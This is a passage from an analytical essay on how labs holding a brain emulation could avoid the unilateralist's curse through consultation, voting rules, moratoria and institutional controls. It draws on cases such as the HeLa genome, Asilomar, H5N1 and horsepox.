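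Consultation fails if the lab does not know who the other holders are, or if they will not talk. Bostrom and colleagues add that well-briefed people often still disagree after a full discussion, and the lab then remains free to release. The lab can also keep asking until it hears the answer it wants. If each of four other labs has a 16% chance of favouring a harmful release, there is a 50% chance that at least one does. A lab can guard against this by asking everyone it can reach and having them write down their estimates before they hear anyone else's.

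Saad suggests that a lab could ask itself, its allies or a non-sycophantic AI model whether anyone else has had the same idea and, if so, why nobody has acted on it. Others may have held back because they saw a problem.

Outside review is more thorough. Reviewers check the evidence and reasoning behind a plan, look for missing considerations, repeat the evaluation by another method, and imagine that the plan has failed and ask what went wrong. In Saad's illustration, ten organisations each misjudge tricky cases 10% of the time. Internal review cuts the error rate to 7%, and outside review to 3%. The chance that none of the ten wrongly goes ahead is about 35% without review, 48% with internal review alone and 74% with outside review.

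Those error rates are invented, and the result depends on every organisation accepting review. If only five of the ten did, the chance of avoiding a wrong release would be about 51%, and the labs that skipped review might well be the careless ones.

In the model, labs are less likely to make a harmful release if they share one reviewer than if each uses its own. If each of the five labs averages its estimate with that of its own equally competent reviewer, the chance of a harmful release falls from 58% to 34%. If all five use the same reviewer, it falls to 24%, because a sceptical reviewer then restrains all the labs. But a reviewer who is wrongly enthusiastic will mislead all of them.

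### Complying without agreeing

Even after consultation and review, the most optimistic lab can still release the emulation. Under a deference norm, labs instead leave the decision to a group, an institution or a named decider. Bostrom and colleagues' slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought". A lab that loses a vote can go on believing that release would do good, publish its arguments and try to win the next vote, as long as it keeps the files private. This norm is easier to follow than the threshold rule because nobody has to calculate how far to discount an estimate or pretend to have changed their mind.

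Open disagreement also keeps later votes informative. If labs adopted the majority's beliefs as well as its decision, they would start to make the same mistakes. A majority of five labs would wrongly approve a release worth −1 about 3% of the time if their errors were independent, but about 11% of the time if the errors had a correlation of 0.5.

Bostrom and colleagues argue that people with different moral theories can accept a rule of deference for different reasons, even when they think it gives the wrong answer. Rule consequentialists, who judge actions by the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them, could treat deference as a moral principle. Others could treat it as a guideline that serves the common good more reliably than following their own estimates. The guideline has less force for a lab with strong evidence that the others lack, but that lab could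 usually show them the evidence.

The least demanding deference norm is to follow existing laws and customs, provided that the curse would disappear if everyone followed them. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could help bioweapons developers, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information especially easy to misuse. Bostrom and colleagues think this agreement may have helped, although it had no legal force. A similar custom among websites that host scientific files could stop a lab from releasing an emulation, but only if nearly all of them joined, since the lab needs just one place to upload it.

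National laws have the same weakness on a larger scale, because the country that views release most favourably is the most likely to permit it. If five countries each had a regulator as accurate as a lab in the model, there would again be a 58% chance that at least one permitted the harmful release. Existing rules may also be biased, or may not cover a new technology.

### One decider or an imagined vote

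The labs could instead let one of them decide for all. Bostrom and colleagues give a deliberately arbitrary example in which only the tallest person able to act may do so. With one decider, the chance of a harmful release falls from 58% to 16%, the same as if only one lab had the emulation, but the chance of missing a good release rises from almost zero to 16%.

Height works as a criterion because it is unrelated to optimism. A rule that let the first lab to finish decide, or any lab that volunteered, might well select an enthusiast, and if it always selected the most optimistic of the five, the risk would return to 58%. Ideally the labs would choose the most accurate judge. A decider whose errors were half the usual size would wrongly release only 2.3% of the time, slightly less often than a majority of five ordinary labs. But the labs would have to identify that judge in advance, and nobody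 would correct its biases. A secret holder also might not know that it was supposed to defer to anyone.

Labs that cannot communicate can each imagine a majority vote among the holders and follow the result they expect. Bostrom and colleagues argue that this method would remove the bias entirely if every lab predicted the vote correctly. They expect the method to help somewhat even if predictions are poor, provided the most optimistic labs realise they are unusually optimistic.

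A lab benefits from imagining how the other labs would vote only if it has some evidence of what they think, such as their public statements about emulated animals. Without such evidence, it has no reason to think its own estimate unusual. If it values release at +0.8 and thinks good and bad releases equally common, its best guess is that most other labs also have positive estimates. It will imagine a vote in favour and release the emulation, as it would have done without imagining the vote.

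A lab that followed the rule literally could even release an emulation against its own judgement because it wrongly thinks the others want it to. If most of five labs are opposed and each has an independent 20% chance of misreading the majority, there is a 67% chance that at least one releases. To match a single decider, each lab could misread the majority only about 3% of the time. A safer rule would let a lab release only if it favours release itself and expects that most of the others do too. If only one of the five labs favours release, the risk under this rule is 20%.

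### Holding a real vote

Where labs can communicate, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each should press for a majority vote among those able to act, accept the result and encourage the others to accept it. The labs need to know who is able to act and trust one another to comply. A majority vote follows the median estimate, so one extreme lab has little influence. If the most optimistic lab in the earlier example exaggerated its estimate from +8 to +100, the average would rise from −10 to about +8, but the median would stay at −11.

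*Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that majority rule makes the fewest errors when an odd number of voters are independent and equally accurate, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If fifteen labs are each right 75% of the time, the majority is wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 30% if the same labs reason well but cannot communicate.

The table compares five ways for the labs to decide. The last column gives the average result if release is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. Labs with perfect knowledge would average 0.5.

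| How five labs decide | Harmful release goes ahead | Good release fails | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | 0.01% | 0.21 |
| Each averages its estimate with its own reviewer's | 34% | under 0.01% | 0.33 |
| One named lab decides | 16% | 16% | 0.34 |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% | 0.47 |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 58% | 0.21 |

A majority vote does not account for how strongly each lab feels. Three labs that value release at +1 would outvote two that value it at −50, so the labs should compare the sizes of their estimates before voting. They also need a rule about repeat votes. If the five labs voted ten times, with fresh, independent estimates each time, they would have a 27% chance of approving the harmful release at least once. Requiring new evidence before each repeat vote would reduce that risk.

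### Spoiling and stricter majorities

Labs that fear a harmful release may want to require everyone's agreement, but any one of them could then block a good release. If nine labs are each right 90% of the time, at least one would wrongly block a good release 61% of the time. A simple majority would do so less than 0.1% of the time.

Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution. In the early years, the Soviet Union often used its veto to keep out new members. In 2011 the United States vetoed a draft resolution condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that it would hinder peace talks. Bostrom and colleagues think that some vetoes reflect national interests and others an honest disagreement about the common good. A lab that vetoed the release of an emulation might similarly be worried about losing its lead or about suffering.

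Labs may also use a veto too rarely. Each may approve a release because it assumes that the others know better, like the jurors in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model. A unanimity rule can then make both mistaken releases and mistaken vetoes common.

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) is more favourable to unanimity. It considers juries that can communicate or end in a mistrial, and finds conditions under which jurors vote honestly and unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule. Labs might gain some of this benefit if they shared their evidence before voting and ran more tests when they failed to agree, instead of treating disagreement as a final refusal.

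Between a bare majority and unanimity, the right threshold depends on how much worse a wrong release is than a wrong delay. If *n* independent labs are each right with probability *a*, and release is equally likely to be good or bad beforehand, then *k* votes in favour make the odds that release is good:

(a / (1 − a))^(2k − n)

The exponent is the number of votes in favour minus the number against. If a wrong release is ten times as bad as a wrong delay, the labs should release only when the odds are better than ten to one. The table applies this rule to labs that are right 75% of the time.

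| Cost of a wrong release, in wrong delays | Votes needed from 5 labs | Votes needed from 15 labs | Harmful release goes ahead (15 labs) | Good release fails (15 labs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 4 | 9 | 0.4% | 6% |
| 100 | 5 | 10 | 0.08% | 15% |
| 1,000 | even 5 are not enough | 11 | 0.01% | 31% |

Fifteen labs can therefore be very cautious without giving every lab a veto. Requiring all fifteen to agree would block 99% of good releases. Five labs have less evidence between them, so they need unanimity at a much lower level of caution.

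These thresholds would be too lenient for labs that tend to make the same mistakes. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) proves that thresholds should be stricter when wrong approvals do more harm, but also that correlated errors can leave some risk that no rule based only on the votes can remove. If the five labs' errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would unanimously approve a release worth −1 about 1.5% of the time, compared with 0.01% if their errors were independent. Requiring unanimity would also block 41% of releases worth +1.

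### Who should vote

One advantage of a vote among labs that hold an emulation is that the electorate is often easy to identify, though less so if some labs keep their emulations secret. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the electorate may also be skewed, because it leaves out people who would be able to act if they hadn't decided long ago that the project was a bad idea. For example, a lab that gave up building a mouse emulation because it feared the emulation would suffer would have no vote on whether to release one.

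The effect could be large. If half of all competent labs abandoned the project because they estimated the value of release at below −1, its true value, the more optimistic half would remain, and each of those labs would have a 32% chance of favouring release. A majority of five such labs would approve it 19% of the time, compared with 3% for five labs chosen at random. Inviting the labs that dropped out would correct much of this bias.

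There is also a moral case for including everyone the decision affects. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, two of the three people able to act are in favour, but almost all of the millions of others affected are against. A public vote would respect those people's interests but might not produce a more accurate answer. The jury theorem works in reverse when voters are more often wrong than right. If 1,001 voters each had a 49% chance of being right, the majority would be right only about 26% of the time. A public vote might therefore be better for deciding which risks people are willing to accept than for deciding whether a mouse emulation feels pain. Bostrom and colleagues also consider limiting the vote to people competent to judge, but do not settle the matter.

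### The HeLa genome

In 2013 two laboratories and a US government agency had to decide how much say to give a family who could not publish the genetic data in dispute but had a lot to lose from its release. The data came from the cells of Henrietta Lacks, a Black woman who had cervical cancer. In 1951 doctors treating her at Johns Hopkins Hospital took a sample of her tumour without her knowledge, and her cells, known as HeLa, became the first human cancer cells to grow endlessly in a laboratory. On 11 March 2013 a team at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) in Germany published the genome of a HeLa cell line and posted the data online without asking her family. Relatives worried that it could reveal private information about them, including their risk of disease.

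*Biospecimen policy* (Hudson and Collins, 2013) states that the team had broken no laws or rules, so deferring to existing rules would not have prevented publication. A vote among the teams holding HeLa genomes might not have prevented it either, because a University of Washington team had sequenced another one in more detail and *Nature* was about to publish it. According to Scientific American's *Deal Reached with NIH over Henrietta Lacks' Cell Line*, neither that paper's reviewers nor the journal had raised privacy concerns, though the team's leader, Jay Shendure, had considered contacting the family. Both teams planned to publish, so this was not a clear case of one optimist overruling sceptical colleagues. The decision went wrong because nobody had consulted the family.

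Scientists also disagreed about the risk. *Post-identifiability in changing sociotechnological genomic data environments* (Akyüz, Goisauf and colleagues, 2023) recounts that EMBL originally said in its press release that the data revealed nothing about the genomes of Lacks or her descendants. Yaniv Erlich, who had shown how to identify people from public genetic data, called this a lie on Twitter, and EMBL later removed the statement. Others argued that withdrawing the data would be futile because so much HeLa data was already public.

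EMBL's team nevertheless took its data down within days, and Shendure's team held back its paper. The journal that had published the genome supported a compromise but was uneasy about the delay. Its editorial, *HeLa Cell Sequela* (2013), said that publishing an article while withholding its data conflicted with the journal's goals.

Francis Collins, director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded Shendure's work, met members of the family three times over four months. They discussed open access, access by application and no access. The family unanimously chose access by application, and NIH (2013) set up a six-member panel, including two relatives, to review requests. The panel makes recommendations to NIH's director, who makes the final decision.

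The relatives' presence has not led to spoiling. *HeLa Genome Data Access Working Group Report Findings to the ACD* (Graham and Jorgenson, 2024) lists three family representatives among the panel's eight members. Of the 98 requests up to December 2024, the director had approved 91 and refused one. NIH staff had rejected five more because the applicants had not answered questions. However, these requests were for biomedical research, which the family already supported. A panel deciding whether strangers may run an emulation would probably disagree more.

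The agreement also has limited reach. Greely and Cho (2013), in *The Henrietta Lacks legacy grows*, call it reasonable but "not completely enforceable", because NIH has power only over research it conducts or funds. Hudson and Collins acknowledge that any suitably equipped lab with other funding could sequence the cells and post the result. They also call the case extraordinary and say it sets no precedent for other stored samples. The New York Times (2013) reports that NIH officials admitted they should have contacted the family when researchers first applied for funding to sequence the genome. For emulation labs, the most useful lesson may be to decide, before scanning a brain, who will have a say over release.

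### The scanned person and the emulation

Someone whose brain becomes an emulation has even more at stake than Lacks's relatives, because the emulation may contain that person's memories. Requiring this person's consent seems better than giving them one vote among many, which would let a few labs outvote a refusal. Collins took this view of future tissue samples, telling *Nature* that researchers should ask people's permission and that "if they say no, no means no".

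Because current mapping methods destroy the brain, the person would have to decide before the scan. They could leave instructions about copying and name someone to interpret them. Their consent would remove one objection to release but would not show that release was a good idea, because the copies would live with the consequences and might object.

A human emulation could give its own opinion on whether to release it, and it would know more than anyone else about what being an emulation is like. But a lab that controls its computer could alter its mood or values before asking, or create a thousand copies to vote the same way. An outside party should therefore ask the emulation, and extra copies should not give it extra votes. Even an honest answer would have limited weight, because an emulation whose makers treat it well may not foresee how strangers would treat its copies.

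A mouse emulation could not vote, so a representative would have to speak for it, much as the relatives on the HeLa panel speak for their family. The representative's job would be harder, because the relatives can state their own wishes, while the representative would have to guess what is good for the mouse.

### Evidence about a file that must not spread

Voters need evidence about an emulation, but sending each of them a copy would create more holders. The HeLa panel's rules offer a partial model. Under NIH's *HeLa Genome Data Use Agreement* (2013), approved researchers get access for a year and may not pass the data on. Collaborators at other institutions must apply separately. Everyone must report security breaches within 24 hours and, with narrow exceptions, destroy their copies when their access ends.

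Such terms reduce the risk from each user, but the total risk grows with the number of users. If each of the 91 approved projects had a hypothetical 1% chance of leaking the data, the chance of at least one leak would be 60%, which would be far too high for an emulation.

A lab could avoid most of this risk by keeping the emulation on its own computers and inviting reviewers to run tests there. The reviewers should choose the tests, because the lab might leave out the ones most likely to reveal distress. They could then give the other labs the results but not the wiring or the fitted parameters. Bostrom and colleagues warn that sharing information may sometimes be the act in dispute, and a full account of how the lab fitted its model could help other people rebuild it. The lab should therefore share test results first, and details of its methods only if the voters need them.

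Some labs may not want to admit that they have an emulation. They could send their estimates to an intermediary they all trust, who would report only how many labs have one and the median estimate. The intermediary would have to check that each lab had an emulation, or one lab could pose as several.

### Labs that insist on release

The other labs may be able to bargain with a lab that wants to release an emulation. Saad suggests that they could make an alternative more attractive, or that the lab could give up this release in return for a better outcome on another issue. A lab that wants epilepsy researchers to use its mouse emulation might agree to host it privately if the others contributed computing time and gave the lab public credit. The lab might also keep the mouse emulation private in return for their support for releasing a worm emulation.

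In the example with estimates from −25 to +8, the four labs that oppose release expect it to do between 4 and 25 units of harm, while the fifth expects only 8 units of benefit. The four therefore have good reason to offer the fifth something it values more than release. A bargain does not require the labs to agree about the facts, and it can work even with a lab that mainly wants money or recognition. However, other labs may learn to threaten release to get a deal. Offering the same support to every holder that keeps its emulation private, whether or not it has threatened release, would weaken the incentive to make such threats.

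Some labs may want to vote but refuse to accept the result. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five countries that could each carry out a geoengineering project. Four agree to follow a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead with the project whatever the outcome. Letting it vote may be unfair, because it would influence the others without giving up its own freedom. Excluding it might also encourage countries to commit to following the vote.

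Excluding a lab that won't agree to follow the vote would do little to reduce the immediate risk. If four labs follow a majority vote and the fifth acts on its own estimate, the chance of a harmful release is 17%, compared with 3% if all five follow the vote. If two labs act on their own estimates, it is 29%. The others could still listen to the fifth lab's evidence without giving it a vote, and they have more reason to bargain with it than with any lab that has agreed to comply. They should ask every lab to commit to the vote before anyone reveals an estimate, while no lab knows whether it will be in the minority.

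## Moratoria and agreed limits on publication

Labs that cannot agree on whether to release an emulation may still agree to postpone the decision. Under a moratorium, they all promise not to release it before a set date or until stated conditions are met. During that time, it doesn't matter which lab is the most optimistic. If all five labs in the model keep the promise, the chance that a release worth −1 goes ahead falls from 58% to zero.

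When the moratorium ends, the labs are again free to release, and the unilateralist's curse returns. If they have learnt nothing during the pause, the chance of a harmful release goes back to 58%. It is 11% if research has halved their typical error, and 3% if they have set up a majority vote, even without better evidence.

A pause also delays good releases. Suppose that release is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, and that a pause halves the labs' errors but reduces the value of a good release by a fifth, because patients wait longer for treatments. Five labs would achieve 0.40 on average if they paused and then voted, 0.47 if they voted immediately, and 0.21 if each acted alone immediately. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, voting after a pause and voting immediately would both achieve about 0.39. A pause therefore makes most sense for labs that cannot yet hold a proper vote,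 suspect they share a mistake, or consider a harmful release much worse than a delay.

### What the labs would have to agree on

A lab that puts a runnable emulation online has clearly released it. The agreement would also have to deal with a lab that sells a copy to a company outside the moratorium, and with one that publishes the wiring map, the fitted parameters and the code on three websites. One possible test is whether a competent team could run the emulation from public material without collecting new data. If it could, whichever lab published the last missing part has released the emulation.

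A moratorium could set its level of detail using the scale in Zanichelli and colleagues' survey, which rates a model on seven features, including the accuracy of its wiring, the share of the brain's neurons it contains and whether its connections change with experience. However, the survey leaves ethics aside, and its scale separates emulations from simulations without identifying which models might suffer. A model with 85% of a mouse's neurons falls short of the survey's threshold for a whole brain, but it might feel as much as one with 95%. A lab could also delete neurons from a model to avoid a moratorium that used this threshold. The cut-off for a moratorium should therefore be lower than the scientific definition of an emulation.

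Choosing which species to cover is harder. The survey concentrates on five species but mentions many others, from bees and cockroaches to macaques, so a fixed list would soon go out of date. The labs could instead follow European Union law on animal experiments, which protects vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses. This would cover the mouse but not the fly. Labs that think insects may suffer would find this too narrow, while others might refuse to sign any agreement that stopped them from publishing a worm emulation.

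The agreement must also bind more than the directors who sign it, because employees and partner institutions may have full copies of the emulation. A start-up that goes bankrupt could sell its emulation to a buyer who never agreed to the limits, so the obligation should pass to whoever acquires the files.

Anyone can notice a breach once an emulation is online, but by then it is too late to stop it, so the labs would do better to watch for earlier signs. They could keep a confidential register of holders, log every copy, and give each copy slightly different parameter values so that they could trace a leaked file to its source. These measures would not make a long pause safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five labs has a 2% chance of a leak per year. The chance of at least one leak is 26% over three years and 91% over 24 years.

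### Precedents in biology

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* about recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments until the risks were clearer. Compliance was voluntary, but researchers appear to have observed the pause. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards matched to its risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines the next year. The guidelines bound only institutions that received its funding, but companies generally followed them too.

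The 1974 pause had advantages that an emulation moratorium might lack. Few labs could do the experiments, and the letter called for the meeting that ended the pause seven months later. The scientists also stopped before doing the work, so no lab had a finished product that one employee could leak. The organisers of Asilomar concentrated on accidents and left wider ethical questions off the agenda. Emulation labs could hardly do the same, because much of their disagreement is about the possible suffering of the copies.

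In February 2003, editors of *Science*, *Nature* and other journals declared that they would change or reject a paper if they judged its potential harm greater than its potential benefit to society. Bostrom and colleagues thought this agreement may have helped. However, it covered only the journals that joined, and each editor decided alone. An author rejected by one journal can submit to another, so whether a paper is published depends on the most permissive editor.

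A dispute over bird flu research tested this kind of screening. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) recount in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that in September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference that his team had made the H5N1 virus contagious between mammals. A second team, under Yoshihiro Kawaoka, reached the same general conclusion by a different method. A US government advisory board recommended against publishing the papers in full. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such experiments, which they extended to about a year. The board withdrew its objection after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared in 2012.

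The researchers kept to their pause, but it covered only new experiments, not existing results. The public argument may even have made matters worse. Lewis, Millett and colleagues warn that a late attempt at secrecy draws attention to the information and shows ill-intentioned people which approaches experts fear most. They recommend deciding how to handle dangerous results before doing the work. For emulations, that would mean negotiating a moratorium before the first lab finishes, while no lab has a product to give up.

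Withholding information can also keep a mistake from being found. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin, toxin H, that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. The journal let them leave out the genetic sequence because no antitoxin was available. This kept the sequence from potential attackers but limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment. When other labs received the organism, their tests contradicted the original findings about the sequence and the antitoxins. A lab that holds back an emulation because it seems to be in distress could also be wrong about the distress. A moratorium should therefore give outside scientists a way to test the emulation on the lab's own computers.

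The horsepox case shows that a voluntary norm can do little once a team and a journal both favour publication. In January 2018 *PLOS One* published a Canadian team's account of synthesising horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus. Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) condemned the work for crossing a red line and bringing the return of smallpox a step closer. Others disagreed. Nautilus' *The Case for More Pox Research* presented horsepox as the possible basis of a better smallpox vaccine. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, argued that such work would remain technically difficult after publication, which would limit misuse by some kinds of people.

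Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether the synthesis of horsepox was a case of the unilateralist's curse. It fits in that one team could act while informed people disagreed about the value of doing so. But nobody knows how many other teams had considered the project and decided against it. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, adds that specialists already knew such a synthesis was possible, and that the main hazard came from publicity that explained the possibility to everyone else.

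Concern about the horsepox work also faded quickly. Koblentz (2020), in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose*, reports that Tonix Pharmaceuticals, which had funded it, announced in January 2020 that it had synthesised another relative of smallpox, and that hardly anyone seemed to notice. An emulation moratorium could weaken in the same way if the first breach caused an outcry but no visible harm.

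These cases probably make restraint look less successful than it is. Lewis, Millett and colleagues mention stories of researchers who quietly destroyed their virus stocks after a surprising and potentially dangerous result. If the stories are true, the researchers' restraint worked partly because nobody heard about it.

### Metzinger's proposed ban

A moratorium on release would leave labs free to build emulations and experiment on them in private. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger goes further and calls for a global ban until 2050 on all research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it.

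Metzinger argues that science has no good theory of consciousness, and no theory of suffering that applies to machines as well as animals. People therefore cannot calculate the risk of what he calls an explosion of negative phenomenology, a vast and perhaps irrevocable increase in conscious suffering. He considers it unethical to run an incalculable risk of that size, so he thinks the research should stop while scientists and philosophers study the problem. Depending on what they find, the ban could end before 2050, be extended or be replaced with more specific rules. Metzinger concedes that these studies might produce the first artificial suffering.

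Metzinger also proposes four conditions that any system must meet to suffer. It must be conscious, have a conscious model of itself, have negative states that become part of that model, and be unable to experience those states as mere representations. Engineers might prevent suffering by blocking any one of the four, but this approach is much less promising for emulations. If a mouse meets all four conditions, and the right computation is enough to meet them, a faithful emulation of the mouse would meet them too, and removing one would make the emulation less faithful.

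Krzanowski (2024), in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, replies that the argument for a moratorium makes a category error: it extends living creatures' capacity to suffer to artificial systems that nobody has built, on the unsupported assumption that any two conscious systems have equivalent minds. Krzanowski thinks such speculation cannot justify a real ban, but accepts the proposal as a general warning against uncontrolled AI development.

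Part of Krzanowski's reply misreads Metzinger as claiming that every conscious system suffers. Metzinger treats consciousness as only one of the four conditions for suffering and says that self-conscious beings who do not suffer are easy to imagine. The case for a ban requires only a serious possibility of suffering. The objection is also weaker against emulations than against other machines, because the makers of emulations deliberately copy the causes of an animal's behaviour. It still has some force if consciousness depends on the physical material of neurons, which an emulation does not copy.

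Another common reply is that a ban goes further than necessary. Some philosophers would prefer licences, an enforceable code of practice and independent review panels like those that oversee animal experiments. They also point out that nobody can say which AI research risks creating consciousness, so a ban might cover almost the whole industry or miss the research that carries the risk. This problem is smaller for emulations, since copying an animal's brain neuron by neuron is one of the clearest routes to a system that might feel. But much of the research would be hard to separate from ordinary neuroscience, and a ban would remove the chance to replace some experiments on living animals.

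### Rules in force in 2026

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology is an obvious place to look for a rule on publishing emulations. UNESCO's 194 member states adopted it in November 2025, and Smedley (2025) reports that it entered into force on 12 November. It is not legally binding, but Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* suggests it could become a starting point for binding laws.

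A brochure from UNESCO's national commissions defines neurotechnology as devices, systems and procedures that interact with the human nervous system. An emulated fly or mouse does not fit this definition. A human emulation might still fall under the UNESCO recommendation, which also covers neural data, meaning data that reveal the structure, activity or function of the nervous system. A human emulation would contain a great deal of such data about the person scanned. The recommendation asks states to require explicit consent or another legal basis before anyone shares neural data.

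On that reading, a lab that published a human emulation without the person's permission would go against the recommendation. A lab that had consent might comply with it no matter what strangers then did to the copies. Neither the brochure nor Inside Privacy's summary mentions emulations, and both describe protections for the people who use neurotechnology or supply the data.

Privacy law may offer even less. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation does not apply to the data of dead people, and anyone whose brain has been mapped with current methods is dead. Other laws, grant conditions or a contract with the scanned person could still affect a particular release. A lab should therefore not take UNESCO's silence as permission, and would need legal advice in every country where it works.

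### Labs and countries outside the agreement

If four of the five labs sign a moratorium and the fifth stays out for reasons unrelated to its estimate, the chance of a harmful release is 16%. But a lab may well refuse to sign because it wants to release. If the outsider is always the lab with the highest estimate, the chance is 58%, the same as with no moratorium. Delaying the moratorium until every lab joins would not solve this, because the most optimistic lab could then prevent it from starting.

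National laws would bind labs that refuse to sign an agreement, but only within each country's borders, and the files are easy to move to a more permissive country. Some countries would also find it hard to restrict publication. Lewis, Millett and colleagues note that Germany's constitution protects freedom of research, and that in 1985 the US government decided to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. The Dutch government tried to apply export controls to the flu research, but critics have called such controls inappropriate for biology.

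Newcomers would weaken even a moratorium that every current holder had signed. Suppose that each year one new lab builds an emulation from public data, does not join the moratorium, and is as good as the current holders at judging whether to release. The chance that at least one newcomer makes a harmful release is 50% after four years and 82% after ten. Hobbyists were using the public fly map within days, which suggests that newcomers could arrive much faster for small brains.

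To slow them down, the labs could also agree to hold back some of the ingredients. Lewis, Millett and colleagues argue that when a danger requires several pieces of information, the piece that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous to publish. For emulations, that piece is probably a method for inferring neurons' behavior from their structure, which Zanichelli and colleagues call an unsolved challenge. But the method could also be very valuable to neuroscience and medicine. Labs would give up less by holding back the fitted parameters for particular animals, though that would only delay a newcomer who had the method.

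### Journals, funders, repositories and computing providers

After the horsepox paper, NTI's *Horsepox Research Accentuates Urgency for Global Action to Reduce Biological Risks* urged researchers, funders and publishers to take responsibility while government oversight lagged. Four kinds of organisation could put pressure on emulation labs in this way.

| Organisation | What it could refuse | Who could get round it |
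|---|---|---|
| Journal | papers from labs that break the moratorium | companies that publish on their own websites, anonymous leakers |
| Funder | grants to labs without an agreed release policy | labs with private money |
| Data repository | hosting the files | anyone who finds another host |
| Computing provider | running large emulations for unapproved users | anyone whose emulation fits on their own machines |

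Funders can act earliest, before an emulation exists. But Lewis, Millett and colleagues observe that life science funders increasingly require researchers to make their data public, so a funder that supported a moratorium would first have to make an exception to its own rules. Its influence would also shrink as private money entered the field. Epstein (2023), in *Private-Sector Research Could Pose a Pandemic Risk*, points to the industry funding behind the horsepox work, and Zanichelli and colleagues think start-ups and other specialised organisations may be better suited than academic labs to large emulation projects.

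Journals could reduce the reward for breaking the agreement by refusing papers that use a wrongly released emulation and papers from the lab that released it. Esvelt proposes a similar boycott in biology, where journals would turn down work that relied on DNA from suppliers that did not screen their orders. Journals matter most to scientists who want credit, but a company seeking customers or investors may not need them. Eon Systems, for example, announced its embodied fly on its own website.

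Repositories have more control over the raw data than over the finished product. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that detailed images of a whole mouse brain would fill about an exabyte, or a million terabytes, which very few organisations could host. They estimate that running a simple mouse model would take only one or two terabytes of memory, which would fit on an ordinary hard drive. A repository could therefore make it much harder to obtain the images needed to build a mouse emulation, but anyone with a copy of the finished emulation could share it.

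Repositories could at least screen uploads for known files. Esvelt suggests that DNA suppliers use one-way encryption to compare orders with a list of dangerous sequences without revealing either the orders or the list. Labs could likewise give repositories encrypted fingerprints of the emulation files they were withholding, and the repositories would block any upload that matched. This would catch exact copies, but a determined leaker could easily evade it by changing every parameter slightly.

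Computing providers could do little about fly or mouse emulations, which need too little hardware. They would have the most influence over human emulations, but they would have to know what their customers were running, and customers with ordinary trade secrets would object to inspection.

These controls don't work well against a determined releaser if they have gaps. When Esvelt wrote in 2018, screening was voluntary and missed about 20% of the synthetic DNA market. If a fifth of repositories ignored a moratorium, a lab set on release would use one of them. Partial coverage would still help with careless labs, which might reconsider after a first refusal.

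Incentives could bring in some of the rest. Esvelt estimates that governments could halve the price of screened DNA for about $500 million a year, so that customers would choose it to save money. Funders of brain research could similarly pay for secure computers on which scientists could use an emulation without receiving a copy. A lab that wanted other people to study its mouse emulation would then have less reason to release it.

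### Ending the pause

The rule for ending a moratorium can bring back the unilateralist's curse. If the labs must agree unanimously to extend it, any one of them can end it too soon. Requiring unanimity to lift it instead lets any one lab block a good release, permanently if that lab never changes its mind. A majority vote makes both mistakes much less likely.

Conditions for lifting the pause need as much care as the voting rule. A pause that lasts "until we know whether the emulation can suffer" may never end, because observing an emulation cannot settle whether it is conscious. The labs could instead choose conditions that an outsider can check, such as independent reviewers completing agreed tests for distress. They should also name the reviewers in advance. Otherwise a lab that opposes release under any circumstances could keep disputing the results.

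A fixed date avoids that dispute, but it arrives whether or not anyone has done the research. The labs could combine the two by letting the pause lapse after, say, three years unless a majority votes to extend it and lists the tests still to be done. They would probably need at least one extension, because the flu researchers planned to stop for 60 days and stopped for a year.

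## When releasing or disclosing against the majority is defensible

A lab that loses a vote on release may still be right, and so may an employee who thinks every lab in a moratorium is hiding something the public should know. Bostrom and colleagues' general rule for such people, the principle of conformity, is that when anyone can act alone, each party should become less willing to do so, until the group no longer acts too often on average. Many admired people in history seem to have broken this rule.

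### Galileo and other dissenters

Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that if everyone in the past had followed the principle, the world might not be better off, because mavericks and dissidents began much of what people now call progress. In the 2013 version of their paper, they admit that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun. They call this implication embarrassing for their argument.

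Hornbein (2020) argues in *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good* that the concession should decide the matter. People already face strong pressure to conform, including loyalty to friends and the threat of losing funding or liberty, and a general principle of conformity would add to it. Hornbein accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, call for caution, but thinks that people working in them already understand the dangers and that well-meaning individuals cause few of those dangers. Hornbein therefore thinks opponents of an action should point to specific harms instead of a general rule.

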